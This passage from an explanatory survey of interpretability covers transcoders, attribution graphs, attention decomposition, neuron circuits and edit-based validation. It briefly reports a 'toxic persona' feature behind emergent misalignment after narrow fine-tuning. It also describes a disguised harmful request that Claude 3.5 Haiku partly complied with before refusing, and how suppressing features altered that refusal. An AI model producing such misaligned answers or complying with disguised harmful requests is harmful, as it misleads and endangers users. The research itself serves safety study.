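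OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also doesn't identify which components write the features it studies. The researchers compared GPT-4o's residual-stream features before and after training on narrow sets of bad examples, and looked for those that had become more active. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its vector to the original model caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model made them less common. A developer could use this feature as a warning sign without knowing which components write it, but would need to trace it further back to repair the weights responsible.

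### Building an attribution graph

Transcoders are better suited to tracing because they stand in for a computation, whereas an autoencoder only re-describes a vector. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, used a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

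a(l) = JumpReLU( W_enc(l) x(l) )

predicted MLP output(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), summed over layers k up to l

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

An attribution graph maps how these features influence one another on a single prompt. To build one, researchers run the original model and record its attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each earlier token) and normalisation values. They hold these fixed and replace the MLP layers with transcoder features. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the true MLP output, they add an "error node" that supplies the difference, so the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.

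Fixing the attention patterns makes every direct connection between features linear. The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes between them, including routes through attention heads. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The researchers trace such contributions back from the output and discard the weak ones. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Finally, they group related features by hand and suppress or activate them in the original model to test the account.

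Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

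These graphs have the opposite bias from searches that score only attention heads. Each feature in the graph replaces part of an MLP layer, while heads appear only within the connections. The graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the heads attended to "Dallas".

Even for MLP layers, a feature's position in the graph may not match the layer where the original model performs the computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" steps. The cross-layer version compressed them into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but it could hide a computation that the model carries out over several layers.

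### How much the transcoders miss

Ameisen and colleagues reported several measures of what their method leaves out, some of them for a smaller research model with 18 layers:

| What the measure covers | Model | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token predictions that change when features replace the MLP layers | 18-layer model | about 50% |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | 18-layer model | 11.5% |
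| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Input to the important nodes that comes from error nodes, in one representative graph | 18-layer model | 20% |
| Influence on the output that can't be traced back to the prompt, in the same graph | 18-layer model | 39% |

The first figure is high partly because errors build up from layer to layer, and partly because the test left out tokens that the model predicted very confidently. The last figure is higher than the one above it because a single error node anywhere along a path prevents that path from being traced back to the prompt.

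A graph could score perfectly on all of these measures without explaining why the attention heads attended to the right words. As a more practical measure, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs provided satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Declining to answer about an unknown name

One of the clearest graphs shows how Haiku avoids making up an answer. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of him. Some features in the graph promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them.

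The "can't answer" features receive input directly from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining seems to be the default. The words "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen this default.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features. These suppress the default "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a sport, apparently at random.

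The same circuit could explain some false answers. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named one that Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

Some of the experiments didn't go as predicted. Activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan was not enough to make the model decline, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The graph probably contains only part of the mechanism.

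A default that favours declining resembles the constant push towards refusal that Siu and colleagues measured in MLP layers. But the graph isn't independent evidence that MLP layers supply this push, because it contains no other kind of component that could supply it.

Haiku's refusals of harmful requests are layered in a similar way. Features for particular dangers activate general "harmful request" features, which activate refusal features. The features for particular dangers respond mostly to ordinary pretraining text, while the general ones respond mostly to conversations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about kinds of harm in pretraining and that later training connects that knowledge to refusal. This fits the finding that base models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

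They also found very few refusal features in transcoders trained only on pretraining text. This is a reason for some caution about Yeo and colleagues' refusal features, which came from autoencoders trained on base models, though Yeo and colleagues checked that these autoencoders still worked on the safety-trained versions.

### When the important step is where to look

When attention patterns are fixed, a circuit graph can leave out the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues showed this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, where Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which shows only that the model copied the name. It doesn't show how attention heads found the name that had followed "Aunt", which work on induction heads had explained years earlier.

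A refusal in Haiku raised the same problem. A user had disguised a dangerous request, and the model began to comply before refusing at the start of a new sentence. In the graph, "new sentence" features helped produce the word "However", which opened the refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues set these features to zero and kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly still refused, using a different opening word. When they let the attention patterns respond to the change, the model continued to comply. The features therefore affected refusal largely by changing where heads attended, which the graph could not show.

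Anthropic's follow-up addresses the gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke down the score that determines how strongly a head attends from the current token *q* to an earlier token *k*. Before normalisation, this score is

score(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ W_QK x(k)

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If features describe both residual-stream vectors, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

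score(q, k) ≈ Σ f(i, q) f(j, k) ( d(i)ᵀ W_QK d(j) ), summed over features i and j

Here f(i, q) is the activation of feature *i* at the current token, and d(i) is that feature's vector. A large positive term means this pair of features increases the head's attention to token *k*. The full calculation also includes constants and the autoencoders' errors. A second calculation measures how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph, so researchers know which heads to examine.

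In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied the name responded to a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at the first "Sally". When the researchers removed this feature from the information that determined where those heads attended, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

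The most surprising example is a question about whether a banana is yellow. The researchers found "concordance" heads, which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance" heads, which do so when they don't. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Shifting the colour features from "yellow" towards "red" in the input to these heads switched the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to respond to whether 18 + 5 = 23.

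Here attention heads perform the comparison as well as fetch information. The comparison happens when the heads compute where to attend, so a graph with fixed attention patterns would not show it. The heads that Pandey found to separate true statements from false ones might work similarly, though they are in different models.

The new method gives more information about attention, partly by giving up information about MLP layers. When two features are many layers apart, there are too many possible routes through heads to calculate. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Connections through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so the explanation of an MLP step may hold only for very similar prompts.

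The method also explains each score separately, although tokens compete for a head's attention. The results are case studies, with no overall figure for what share of behaviour the method explains. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, heads attended to the option that had "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid much of how the model had recognised the correct date.

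Other researchers have tried to explain attention without a trained set of features. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced the signals passed between attention heads in GPT-2 during the "Mary and John" task and found redundant paths. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) looked for low-dimensional signals written at one token that cause a head to attend to that token from another token.

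### Circuits made of MLP neurons

Transcoders and autoencoders take a lot of computing power to train, and their errors can hide what a model is doing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided both problems by building circuits from MLP neurons. They tested these circuits on Llama-3.1-8B using subject-verb agreement, where "The parents" should be followed by "are" and not "is".

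They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and replaced the activations of the rest with averages. If *m* is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, then

faithfulness = [ m(circuit) − m(all neurons averaged) ] / [ m(full model) − m(all neurons averaged) ]

A circuit of about 200 neurons had a faithfulness close to 1, meaning it left almost nothing unexplained by this measure. In Llama-3.1-8B, 200 neurons have about as many weights as two attention heads. Circuits that also specified the connections between neurons reached only a little over 80%.

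Earlier studies made neurons look worse, partly because of what they measured. Many used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as their units. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations before the output matrix mixes them, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than neurons on all their measures, but they selected neurons by activation rather than by effect on the output.

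The test averaged out only MLP neurons and left attention running, so the near-perfect score doesn't mean that 200 neurons could do the task without attention. In "The secretaries near the cars", the model needs information about the subject, "secretaries", when it reaches "cars", and only attention can bring that information forward. The ranking method also holds attention patterns fixed, so, like a transcoder graph, it misses any effect that comes from changing those patterns.

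Arora and colleagues also traced the "Dallas" question in the instruct version of Llama. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into groups much like those in Haiku. Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. On most of the 50 questions of this kind, changing one neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital. These results are good evidence that single neurons can be meaningful units, at least on simple factual tasks. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

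### Checking a graph against a known edit

Researchers rarely know a model's true circuit, so it is hard to tell whether an attribution graph is right. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) made edits at known locations in Gemma-2-2B using MEMIT, which changes facts by editing several MLP layers. They compared the graphs before and after each edit, using a transcoder trained on the original model.

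One MEMIT edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location in the model from Paris to Rome. New features then appeared in the graph at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" in layers 7 to 10, which were among the layers MEMIT had edited, so the graph showed the edit in roughly the right place. Others appeared near the end of the network, where the model produces its answer. Some of the new features responded to Roman history and the papacy, while features for the Louvre and the French Revolution disappeared.

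The comparison also picked up a lot of noise. Across 500 edits, 94% of the features in the edited model's graphs counted as newly appeared. Only 14% of features remained after the researchers discarded changes no larger than those on related facts that the edit should not have affected. A few features in the case studies also recurred across a dozen unrelated edits, so they may reflect the editing method rather than any particular fact.

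To test whether the selected features mattered, Friedman and Song changed groups of them in the unedited model. Activating the top 5% of features associated with the new answer raised its score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features ranked only by their influence in the graph. The selected features had little or no advantage for suppressing the old answer. Changing them lowered its score by 42.4, compared with 41.3 for the most influential features, and with the noise filter on, the most influential features did better.

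The graphs became less complete where the edit had changed the model. The share of influence that could be traced back to the prompt fell by about 30 percentage points on prompts about the edited fact, but hardly changed on related prompts. Training the transcoder further on the edited model, using general text, did not reverse the drop. Safety researchers could face the same problem if they used an old transcoder to examine a newly fine-tuned model, because the transcoder might explain the new behaviour worst.

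Knowing where MEMIT wrote the new fact also doesn't show where the model stored the old one, as Hase and colleagues' results on editing showed. MEMIT changes only MLP weights, so *Circuit-Diff* tests the graphs on the kind of component they were built to explain. A similar test for attention could edit a head's query or key matrix so that the head attends to a different token. A standard graph would show the new flow of information but not the reason for it, whereas Kamath and colleagues' method might show both.
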